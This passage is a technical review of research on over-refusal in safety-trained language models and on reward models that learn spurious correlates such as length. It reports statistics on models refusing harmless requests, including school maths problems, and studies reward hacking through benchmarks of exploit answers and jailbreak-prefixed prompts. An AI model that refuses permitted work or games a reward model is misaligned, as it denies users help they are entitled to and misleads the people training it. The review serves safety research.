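To reduce these refusals, Xue and colleagues use the harmless rewrites, which keep the triggers, as the benign requests in the loss. Each harmful request and its rewrite then form a counterfactual pair, like a film review and its edited copy. Such benign requests usually come from Alpaca instead, but a typical Alpaca request has neither the harmful intent nor the wording that went with it. In the forum example, it would be a comment with neither a threat nor swearing. The rewrites add the missing case, a comment with swearing but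 no threat.

The table compares about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 rewrites. The first five rows give the percentage of harmless requests that Llama3-Uncensored refused, and the last three give the percentage of harmful requests that it did not refuse ("attack success"). Koala contains general chatbot requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SQL-1K contains database tasks. JailbreakBench has a harmful set and a benign set in the same format. In the reinforcement-learning columns, the model wrote its own responses, received a reward from a rule-based check, and was penalized for drifting too far from the original model.

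| Test | Before | Fine-tuned, Alpaca | Fine-tuned, rewrites | Reinforcement, Alpaca | Reinforcement, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 | 6.67 | 4.44 |
| JailbreakBench, benign | 10 | 96 | 56 | 67 | 18 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| SQL-1K | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| OR-Bench, hard | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 | 98.48 | 57.09 |
| SorryBench (attacks) | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 | 8.22 | 25.33 |
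| JailbreakBench, harmful (attacks) | 80 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| HEx-PHI (attacks) | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 | 0.30 | 9.70 |

The rewrites greatly reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it. In the paper's table, the model refused 21.11% of Koala requests after fine-tuning on the rewrites, up from 5% before training, which contradicts the paper's statement that this fine-tuning brought refusals below their original level. Only reinforcement learning brought the Koala rate slightly below 5%. The paper's summary averages are also unreliable, since the same untrained model averages 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another.

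Attack success rose along with helpfulness, so the model may have become more willing to answer everything. JailbreakBench includes both harmful and benign requests, which helps to check this. After reinforcement learning with Alpaca, the model refused all of the harmful requests and 67% of the benign ones, a gap of 33 points. With the rewrites, it refused 95% and 18%, a gap of 77 points. For fine-tuning, the gap grew from 4 points to 41. A general shift towards answering would not widen the gap this much, so the model had become better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

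However, the Alpaca run may be an unusually weak comparison. The fine-tuned model refuses 96% of school mathematics problems, which share little wording with requests for help with a burglary, so it has learned to refuse in general. Generic examples do not always fail this badly. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary Llama-3-8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, it still answered 59% of the OR-Bench prompts, whereas the Alpaca run in the table refused nearly all of them.

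Comparing the rewrites with each other avoids this problem. Xue and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the level 2 and level 3 versions as the benign data. Koala refusals rose from 21.11% to 54.56% and 60.34%, about as high as with Alpaca, while attack success on SorryBench fell from 7.95% to 3.46% and 4.23%. GPT-4o wrote all these versions from the same requests, so their closeness to the harmful originals seems to matter. The jump at level 2 is surprisingly large for an edit that drops at most one element.

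The rewriting may also introduce a new correlate. The harmless request about the filing cabinet contains the word "legally", which the harmful one lacks. If many rewrites include such assurances, the model could learn to rely on them, even though anyone with bad intentions can add one. Testing the model on harmful requests with "legally" inserted would show whether this had happened.

All of these figures depend on a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". If a reply contains no such phrase, it counts as an answer even when it is vague, and a lecture on the dangers of burglary can count as a successful attack. Lu and colleagues rescored their own results for one model with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as judges, and individual compliance rates differed from the phrase-based ones by up to 12 points. Errors of that size would not explain a fall from 67% to 18%.

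### Pulling the two kinds of request apart

If refusals spread to harmless requests because the model represents them much like harmful ones, one possible remedy is to make the representations more distinct before refusal training starts. Lu and colleagues do this with a short preliminary stage called contrastive refinement, using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset. At a middle layer, the model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. Contrastive refinement adjusts the layers up to that point so that these representations become more similar for prompts from the same set and less similar for prompts from different sets.

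The loss compares representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It stops pushing a mixed pair apart once their similarity falls below 0.25, and stops pulling a matching pair together once it exceeds 0.75. Pairs further from these targets receive more weight. The later layers stay frozen during this stage, which takes less than a minute of GPU time and is followed by ordinary refusal training.

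Lu and colleagues compare this with ordinary refusal training and with a version that adds the XSTest prompts and helpful answers to the ordinary training data. The second comparison is a useful control because it uses the same harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts answered, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged safe.

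| Model and training | XSTest | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 66 | 34 | 87 | 80 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest answers added | 74 | 53 | 85 | 83 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage first | 93 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 79 | 59 | 89 | 85 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest answers added | 84 | 59 | 87 | 85 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B, contrastive stage first | 93 | 85 | 92 | 90 | 91 |

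The XSTest scores are weak evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar requests, because the XSTest prompts were also training data. On the other benchmarks, the contrastive stage beat both alternatives, while safety fell by at most two points. Adding the same prompts as ordinary examples had much less effect. They made up only about 1% of that training set and, unlike the prompts GPT-4o wrote for Xue and colleagues, were not written to match the particular harmful requests in the set.

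The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the model could have separated them by style instead of harm. XSTest's unsafe prompts can help test this because they resemble its safe ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusal rose for the unsafe prompts during the later refusal training but stayed stable for the safe ones. This suggests that at least this model, the smallest of the three, had learned more than the style of a dataset.

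The mathematical argument is less convincing. Lu and colleagues claim to prove that making the representations less similar also reduces K. Their proof requires the product of two gradients' lengths to be no larger than the gradients' inner product, apart from a small error. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product is at least as large as the inner product, so the step fails unless the gradients point in nearly the same direction. The case for the method therefore depends on measurements, which showed that K between harmful and harmless XSTest prompts fell after the contrastive stage, although that stage's training data included the harmless prompts.

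The stage also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 56% to 51% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, another science test. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 51% to 59%.

### Refusals without the stock phrase

Both remedies so far leave the refusals unchanged. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, instead keep the harmful requests and change the target answers. They found that 1,922 of 2,163 responses from a widely used safety dataset begin with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason.

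The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model, to produce several versions of 256 refusals. One version contained only the statement and another only the reason. In other versions, they moved the statement to the middle or the end, or made the reasons more or less specific. For example, a request-specific reason is that counterfeiting money is illegal, while a generic one is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. They then fine-tuned base models on each version together with 1,024 Alpaca examples. Base models are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse.

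These are the percentages of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so lower is better there.

| Form of the refusals in training | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement in the middle of the reason | 58 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Reason, then statement | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
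| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Generic reason only | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Request-specific reason only | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Dropping the statement raised the share of safe XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71%. A trained model then told a user that blowing up a house was illegal and dangerous, but gave instructions for blowing up a balloon. The three other model families in the main experiment gained 24 to 28 points, and versions with 70 and 72 billion parameters gained 25 and 37 points, respectively.

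Safety declined slightly. On MaliciousInstruct, harmful answers rose from 2% to 6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B, and the request-specific version reached 8% for Mistral. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses instead, the reason-only figures were 2% and 0%. On four sets of requests that include attempts to trick the model, average harmful compliance was one percentage point lower without the statement for both models. General abilities stayed about the same on average, although Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K dropped from 76% to 69%.

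The choice of judge matters because a refusal that only gives a reason often lacks the phrases that Xue and colleagues search for. Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge, with strict instructions to count evasive replies as refusals. On harmless prompts, it agreed well with human judges (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Longer responses do not explain the gain. The model trained on reasons cut to their first sentence answered 74% of the safe XSTest prompts, and those reasons averaged 98 characters, compared with 89 for the bare statements. The content of the reasons also seems to matter, because generic and request-specific reasons produced different results despite having nearly the same form. A stricter control would pair each harmful request with a reason written for a different one.

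Kim and Kim also tested whether the statement attaches to particular words. They picked five keywords (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained one model for each, adding the statement only to refusals of requests containing that keyword. All other refusals gave only a reason. They tested each model on 50 harmless requests per keyword. The Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the statement on "shoot" refusals answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" requests, while the other four models answered 88% to 90%.

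The same pattern held across four model families. For every keyword, compliance was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the model that had seen the statement with that keyword. Because the experimenters chose the correlate, this is direct evidence of which feature the refusal attached to. The effect sometimes spread beyond the chosen word. Compliance with harmless "money" requests fell from 60% to 42% even in the Llama models where the statement accompanied a different keyword.

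Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token, which is zero when the model is certain how to begin and grows as more openings become plausible. On safe XSTest prompts, it was 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B trained with the statement and 0.84 for the model trained on reasons alone. Kim and Kim then replaced the representation of one word at a time in each prompt with that of a blank space and recorded how the entropy changed. They manually classified 79 prompts and found that the model trained with the statement was mainly sensitive to a risky word in 48 and to a meaningless word in 24. The model trained on reasons alone was sensitive to meaningful content in 78.

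This fits the keyword experiment, but it depends on human judgement about which words are meaningful. The measure also tracks how certain the model is about its opening, which is related to the decision to refuse but not the same.

### Why a reason after the refusal comes too late

A reason should help the model to work out why a request is harmful, yet adding one after the statement lowered compliance with safe XSTest prompts from 48% to 39%. The likely explanation lies in how a language model learns a response. The loss is a sum over tokens,

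ℓ(x, y) = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

and each term takes everything before that token as given. If the response begins with "I'm sorry", the later terms teach the model to produce a reason for a refusal that it has already begun. They do not directly train the choice between refusing and answering, which the model makes at the first few tokens. Those tokens follow much the same formula whatever the harmful request, so any common feature of the requests will do to predict them. When the response begins with "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model must use the content of the request from the start.

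The first few words of a response can strongly affect whether a language model refuses a request. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first few tokens of a response and let the untuned base model Olmo-3-7B continue. When the response began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both safe and unsafe XSTest prompts, including a question about stopping a Python process. When it began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", the model reasoned about the request first and refused more selectively. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning in Olmo's later training data.

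The exact form of the opening also mattered. With "Okay" and a comma but no line breaks, the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 0.2% for the version with line breaks. Wang and colleagues also inserted "Okay" later in answers to mathematics problems. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it from the third paragraph onwards reduced accuracy to below 31%. Mathematics is a different task, but the result suggests that a cue to reason can fail once the response has taken another direction.

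Kim and Kim found that a stock opening can make a model answer fewer safe prompts even if the opening doesn't mention refusal. When they began each reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama-3.1-8B answered 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 71% for reasons alone. Replacing the original refusal statements with 15 in varied styles raised that share from 39% to 55%, so repetition accounts for part of the problem. Asking the trained models to think step by step before answering did not close the gap.

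The opening cannot be the whole explanation, though. When the statement came at the end, the response began with the reason, as in reason-only training, but the model answered only 60% of the safe prompts, compared with 71% after reason-only training. Moving the statement from the beginning to the end raised the answer rate by 21 points, and removing it raised the rate by another 11. Perhaps training the model to write the statement anywhere in a response makes it more likely to refuse.

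How much a reason after the statement helped also depended on the amount of safety data. With 2,048 refusals instead of 256, the model trained on statements alone answered 16% of safe XSTest prompts, the one trained on statements followed by reasons answered 35%, and the one trained on reasons alone answered 70%.

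## Reward models trained on counterfactual answers

A reward model has to infer from each comparison why the losing answer lost, and it can easily mistake length for the reason. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and found that the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time, so a reward model could reach that accuracy just by choosing the longer answer.

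Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate for the longer answer corresponds to a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Even this small bonus can have a large effect on which answers a chatbot gives. In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the best. If the answers are equally good, any bonus for length decides the choice. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to pick from 64 answers, its picks averaged 2,992 characters, compared with 1,770 for their corrected model.

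The reward model also gives higher scores to bold type, bullet points and openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" if they are more common among the answers raters preferred, so plain answers score lower by comparison. If raters had preferred brevity, the reward model would have learned to penalize length instead.

### Answers paired with the wrong prompt

Liu and colleagues' correction relies on an answer having the same length and format whatever the prompt, while its usefulness depends on the prompt. Their causal graph has a prompt X, two answers Y₁ and Y₂, and a verdict C. S is how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other, so it depends on X, Y₁ and Y₂. A represents artifacts such as length, which depend only on the answers. S affects the verdict, and the aim is to train a reward model in which A does not. If S and A always agree in the training data, no amount of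 that data can show whether A affects the verdict, as with the threats and swearing.

To break the link, the researchers give each prompt the answers from two other comparisons, chosen at random. Together with its own two answers, each prompt then has six, which form 15 pairs. One pair is the original comparison. Eight pairs contain one of the prompt's own answers and one borrowed answer, and the prompt's own answer is labeled as preferred. The other six contain two borrowed answers and are labeled as ties.

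In the eight mixed pairs, a prompt's rejected answer wins as often as its preferred answer, and half of the answers they beat were originally preferred and half originally rejected. Artifacts such as length and bold type are therefore equally common, on average, among winning and losing answers, and only relevance to the prompt predicts which answer wins.

Most of these pairs are too easy to teach the model much, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value, which was 0.5 for a tie. The final training set had 2.4 million examples. By that count, the ordinary model was clearly wrong on roughly a third of the pairs it scored, although every pair could be judged on relevance alone.

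Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model from 2024, and were tested on RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, a set of trickier questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, but Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

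A higher average doesn't show that the model stopped using artifacts, so the researchers also planted one. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data and trained both kinds of reward model on this data. They then added the same phrase to a random share of a chatbot's answers and used each reward model to select among them. The augmented model selected fewer answers with the phrase than the ordinary one. This is good evidence of redirection because the researchers chose the correlate themselves, as in the keyword experiment with refusals.

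The rule that ranks a rejected answer above any foreign answer is questionable because it assumes the rejected answer is still acceptable. For a harmful request, the rejected answer may be the one that gives the instructions, and the rule then rewards it for being on topic.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Foreign answers teach a reward model to recognise relevance, but they say little about why one relevant answer is better than another. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, address this with a method called CROME, which edits the answers themselves. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, does most of the work:

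1. It reads a question with two answers and lists five attributes that a good answer needs, with weights that sum to 1. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
2. For each attribute, it names five things that raise or lower it.
3. It rewrites the preferred answer to make one attribute worse, and the rejected answer to make one attribute better, while trying to leave the rest alone. To lower accuracy in the global warming answer, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter".
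4. It checks each rewrite and discards those that fail.

Each rewrite and its original form a causal pair with a known winner. The researchers then place pairs of answers, both original and edited, under an unrelated question and label them "tie". They call these irrelevant-query neutrals. Starting from about 60,000 comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset, this produces roughly 21 times as much data.

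The same filter that Liu and colleagues used cuts the total to about 3.5 times the original. It keeps a causal pair if an ordinary reward model gives the right answer a probability below 0.8, and a tied pair if that model gives either answer a probability above 0.7. A strong preference between two off-topic answers must come from something other than relevance, so the filter finds pairs that trigger the model's biases without anyone having to specify those biases.

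Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = −Σ ln σ(r(A_w) − r(A_l)) + λ · Σ −½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

The first sum runs over original and causal pairs, where A_w is the winner and A_l the loser. The second runs over tied pairs, where Δ is the difference between the two scores, and it is smallest when Δ = 0. The researchers set λ to 1. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would push tied answers apart, but its text makes clear that it means a plus.)

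When the difference in reward Δ between two tied answers is small, the loss on the pair is approximately ln 2 + Δ²/8. Suppose a linear reward model gives length a weight w, and two off-topic answers differ only in length, by d. Then Δ = w·d, and the tied pair adds a penalty of w²·d²/8 to the loss. This penalty has the same form as the λ · w_r² term that suppressed swearing in the first worked example, but here nobody had to identify length as the correlate.

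### A theorem about ideal edits

The preprint of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that the conference version reduces to a remark. The theorem assumes k causal attributes C and ℓ correlates P, each either present (1) or absent (0). The true reward depends only on the causal attributes and their pairwise products, and most of the coefficients are zero. The learned reward may also use correlates and their products with causal attributes. An ideal edit flips one causal attribute and changes nothing else.

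If an edit switches on attribute j, the learned reward changes by

a_j + Σ a_ji · C_i + Σ b_jl · P_l.

A correlate that acts alone drops out, because both answers share it. A correlate can still matter through a product with C_j, but its value varies from one answer to the next. With enough edited pairs, a regression that limits the total size of its coefficients can discover that these products contribute nothing. Ignoring constants, the error in the estimated coefficients is at most about

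‖θ_rest‖₁ · (1/k + √(ln(k + ℓ) / m)),

where m is the number of edited pairs and ‖θ_rest‖₁ is the total size of the true coefficients left over after setting aside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to k. If nothing is left over, the error is zero.

This result is attractive because it depends on the number of correlates only through a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 10 correlates to 10,000 raises ln(k + ℓ) from 2.7 to 9.2, so about 3.4 times as many pairs would compensate for a thousand times as many correlates.

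The theorem assumes that editing a causal attribute never changes a correlate. But CROME includes tied pairs because edits do change correlates. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. The theorem also covers training on edited pairs alone, while CROME also trains on the original comparisons, in which length still predicts the winner. The theorem explains why good edits should help, but it doesn't guarantee that CROME ignores unknown correlates.

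### Results on ordinary and reworded tests

Srivastava and her colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with their own rerun of Liu and colleagues' method, RRM. They trained two kinds of reward model from Gemma-2-9B-IT. A pairwise model compares both answers and picks the better one, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each answer separately. The last column gives accuracy on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect which answer is judged better, such as paraphrasing them or adding typing errors. Srivastava and her colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because it had not been released.

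| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise, CROME | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 |
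| Bradley–Terry, CROME | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 |

RRM again helped most on Chat Hard, but its gain for the pairwise model was only 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 in the original study, which used about ten times as many comparisons. CROME's advantage is mainly in Safety and Reasoning. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, the pairwise CROME model scored slightly below the ordinary one (74.0% against 74.6%). One would expect this if the CROME model had stopped relying on correlates that help only on data like its training set.

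Extra data doesn't explain CROME's lead over RRM. RRM's average stayed below 83% even with 25% or 50% more examples, while CROME scored about 86% with fewer examples than RRM had. A stronger dataset narrows the gap. With 20,000 comparisons from Skywork, the four-category averages were about 85% for the ordinary model, 89% for RRM and 90% for CROME. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, CROME led RRM by only 1.6 points overall and did worse than the ordinary model on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

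The reWordBench results are weaker evidence of redirection than they first appear. In the pairwise-model run that the researchers break down by type of change, CROME beat RRM by an average of 9.1 points over 23 types. Four of these types put a "jailbreak" text, meant to trick a chatbot into compliance, in front of a harmful request. Those four account for 5.7 of the 9.1 points, nearly all of it from three of them, and the average gain on the other 19 types is about 4 points. When the change was to append the losing code to the winning code and vice versa, CROME did 31 points worse than RRM.

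The relative loss of accuracy from rewording also changed little. It was 21.8% for the ordinary pairwise model, 21.5% for RRM and 19.8% for CROME, by the researchers' measure. For the Bradley–Terry models, it was 19.8%, 20.8% and 18.8%, in the same order. CROME therefore does better on reworded examples mostly because it judges all examples more accurately, not because it is less sensitive to rewording.

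A test on length gives better support. It used 761 RewardBench examples in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. The ordinary model chose correctly in 63.5% of them, RRM in 67.7% and CROME in 83.2%. A model that had learned to prefer short answers would also do well here, but CROME's high overall accuracy is evidence against that. The correct answer to a harmful request is often a brief refusal, so some of this gain may come from CROME's advantage in safety.

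### Causal pairs and tied pairs

The researchers also trained versions of CROME with different kinds of tied pairs. One kind pairs an answer with its paraphrase. In another, the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one on every causal attribute but keeps the rejected answer's style. The table gives the difference from RRM in percentage points for pairwise models.

| Pairs added to the original data | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
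|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Causal, and ties under an irrelevant question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Causal, and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Causal, and matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Causal, and ties of the irrelevant-question and matched-content kinds | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

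In the paper's results, paraphrase ties and matched-content ties slightly lowered the RewardBench average, and ties under an irrelevant question lowered the reWordBench score. These results contradict the paper's claim that every version with tied pairs beat the version without them.

Causal pairs alone account for the whole gain in Safety and nearly all the gain in Reasoning. Ties under an irrelevant question add 7.7 points on Chat Hard, which is also where RRM, which relies on mismatched prompts, gained most. A plausible reason is that many wrong answers there are well written but don't follow the prompt, so a model has to compare them closely with the prompt to reject them.

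All of these versions include the causal pairs, so the table can't show what tied pairs would do alone. Liu and colleagues ran the reverse test with RRM, removing its ties and keeping the pairs in which an on-topic answer beats a foreign one. A chatbot trained with that version did almost as well on one benchmark and slightly better on another. In both methods, then, most of the improvement comes from pairs with a winner, even though the tied pairs were designed to make the model ignore correlates.

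### Whether correlates can stay unnamed

Srivastava and colleagues claim that intervening on causal attributes is enough and that nobody needs to list the correlates. Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, with a short proof, that training on their augmented data removes the effect of artifacts on the verdict. A simple formula shows why neither claim can hold in general. Suppose a reward model computes

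score = relevance × (quality + length),

where relevance is 1 for an answer to the question asked and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are positive. Two irrelevant answers both score 0, which is a tie. A relevant answer beats an irrelevant one. If an edit improves quality and leaves length alone, the improved answer wins. The model satisfies every rule of both methods and still rewards length whenever it matters. In the linear model above, a tied pair reduced the weight on length everywhere, but a neural network can learn to ignore length only for irrelevant answers. The planted-phrase experiment suggests that networks don't learn this exception completely, which is an empirical finding and not a consequence of the causal graph.

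Ties can also make the reward model give less weight to a quality that matters. Correct spelling improves an answer to any question, but a tie between answers that differ in spelling, placed under an irrelevant question, teaches the model that spelling makes no difference. If the list of attributes omits spelling, no causal pair corrects this. The same gap appeared when editors changed a film reviewer's opinion but not the remarks about the plot.

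The edits also change correlates such as length. In the global warming example, the language model lowered completeness by emptying the table's description column, which made the answer much shorter, and lowered conciseness by adding repetition, which made it longer. Srivastava and colleagues found that the length difference between winner and loser across all causal pairs clustered around zero, more tightly than in the original comparisons. This rules out a large overall bias towards long answers, but opposite biases for different attributes could still cancel in the total.

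A language model also chooses which attributes are treated as causal. Format is often a correlate, but listing it was reasonable here because the user had asked for a table, which shows the advantage of making a new list for each question. However, the model also listed an introductory sentence acknowledging the question as a way to improve format. The instructions for this step had told the model which answer the rater preferred, and that answer opened with "Sure, here is a table", which is very close to the phrase that Liu and colleagues planted as an artifact. The same list counts unnecessary introductory phrases against conciseness. A correlate can thus enter the training data as a cause and be reinforced by newly written pairs.

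Different language models also produce different lists. On 50 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller Google model, agreed on about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes, depending on which model judged the overlap. When Gemma-3 supplied the attributes and edits, CROME's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from about 8 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

CROME may therefore mostly pass on the larger model's judgments. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge RewardBench directly, without a list of attributes. It scored 85.0%, while the smaller reward model trained on its edits scored 87.9%, so copying verdicts can't fully explain the smaller model's performance. In another control, they edited answers along five attributes that are usually irrelevant, including length, emoji and the use of the passive voice. The resulting reward model was clearly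 worse than CROME, which indicates that the choice of attributes matters, not just the extra text. A closer control would use sensible attributes taken from a different question.

### Chatbots trained on the corrected rewards

A reward model is useful only if it improves the chatbot trained with it. Both teams used Gemma-2-9B-IT to write several answers per prompt, used each reward model to select the best and worst, and trained the chatbot directly on those pairs. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares the chatbot's answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the chatbot would win if the answers were equally long. ODIN, an earlier method, trains separate outputs for length and quality, so it requires specifying length as the correlate.

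| Study and reward model | Length-controlled wins (%) | Raw wins (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| Liu and colleagues, ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| Liu and colleagues, RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, ordinary | 52.4 | 77.7 | 3,572 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, ODIN | 41.5 | 38.5 | 1,866 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 3,774 |
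| Srivastava and colleagues, CROME | 59.9 | 78.5 | 3,445 |

In the first study, naming length alone produced most of the improvement in length-controlled wins, and RRM made answers much shorter. In the second, ODIN did worse than the ordinary model, and RRM made answers slightly longer. RRM's effect on length therefore depends on the comparisons and training procedures, which differed between the studies. CROME improved the length-controlled win rate by 7.5 points over the ordinary model, but its answers were only 4% shorter.

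CROME also did better in best-of-N selection. With 32 answers to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick to RRM's in 45.5% of cases, preferred RRM's in 22.0%, and called the rest ties. On WildGuardTest, which contains harmful and harmless requests, the chatbot complied with 39.4% of the harmful ones when CROME chose from 32 answers, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary reward model. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near 6%. With only two answers to choose from, however, the chatbot complied with about 32% of harmful requests under each reward model. Choosing from more answers therefore made the chatbot less safe with all of them, though CROME slowed the decline.

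Outside evidence on these methods is limited. The paper *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes RRM's use of random answers as effective in its own experiments. Srivastava's group reran RRM as a baseline, but most of its members work at Google DeepMind, as do most of Liu's.

### Changing the model instead of the data

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model and leave the comparisons as they are. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from h. Their method, CausalRM, splits h into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the score from the causal part alone.

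Several extra losses control the split. One limits how much information the causal part can carry. Another requires the two parts together to reconstruct h, so that the split doesn't discard information. A second predictor learns to predict the rater's preference from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split to make that prediction fail. It does this through gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the predictor's gradient before it reaches the layers that produce the two parts.

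The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models as reward models for mathematics and for general dialogue. They report more accurate rewards, better chatbots after reinforcement learning, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

The losses treat whatever predicts the rater's choice as causal, even if it is only a correlate. If longer answers usually win, length predicts the choice, so the second predictor can use any trace of length in the non-causal part. Gradient reversal then removes length from that part, and the reconstruction loss encourages keeping it in the causal part, where it can affect the score. The limit on information may counteract this by discarding features that add little to the prediction. But when a correlate and a cause always agree, nothing in the method indicates which to discard. CROME gets this information from a language model, with the errors described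 above, while CausalRM has no source for it.

*HARVE* (2026) instead supplies examples of the correlates. Its test set, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 matched pairs of a good answer and one that exploits a reward model's weakness, covering 13 kinds of exploit. All eight reward models tested were vulnerable, with severe failures on some kinds. The repair uses a small number of such pairs to find the directions in h that go with selected exploits. If w is the list of weights that turns h into a score, and u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the exploits, the edited weights are

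w′ = w − Σ (w · u_i) u_i.

Moving along those directions then no longer changes the score. The edit needs no further training, and the paper reports that it beats fine-tuning and preserves the reward model's general ability. The edit can remove only exploits that the example pairs reveal, a limitation that RRM and CROME are designed to avoid.

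## Preference pairs that differ in one respect

RRM and CROME correct a reward model, which developers then use to train a chatbot. Many developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, so any correlate in the comparisons can directly affect its answers. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In a minimal preference pair, the preferred and rejected answers differ in as few respects as possible, which should leave DPO fewer correlates to learn.

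### What cancels in a short pair

DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to earn a high reward r without moving far from the original model, π_ref. If β sets the cost of moving, the best possible model gives answer y to prompt x the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β · ln(π / π_ref) + β · ln Z(x). The second term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. This leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

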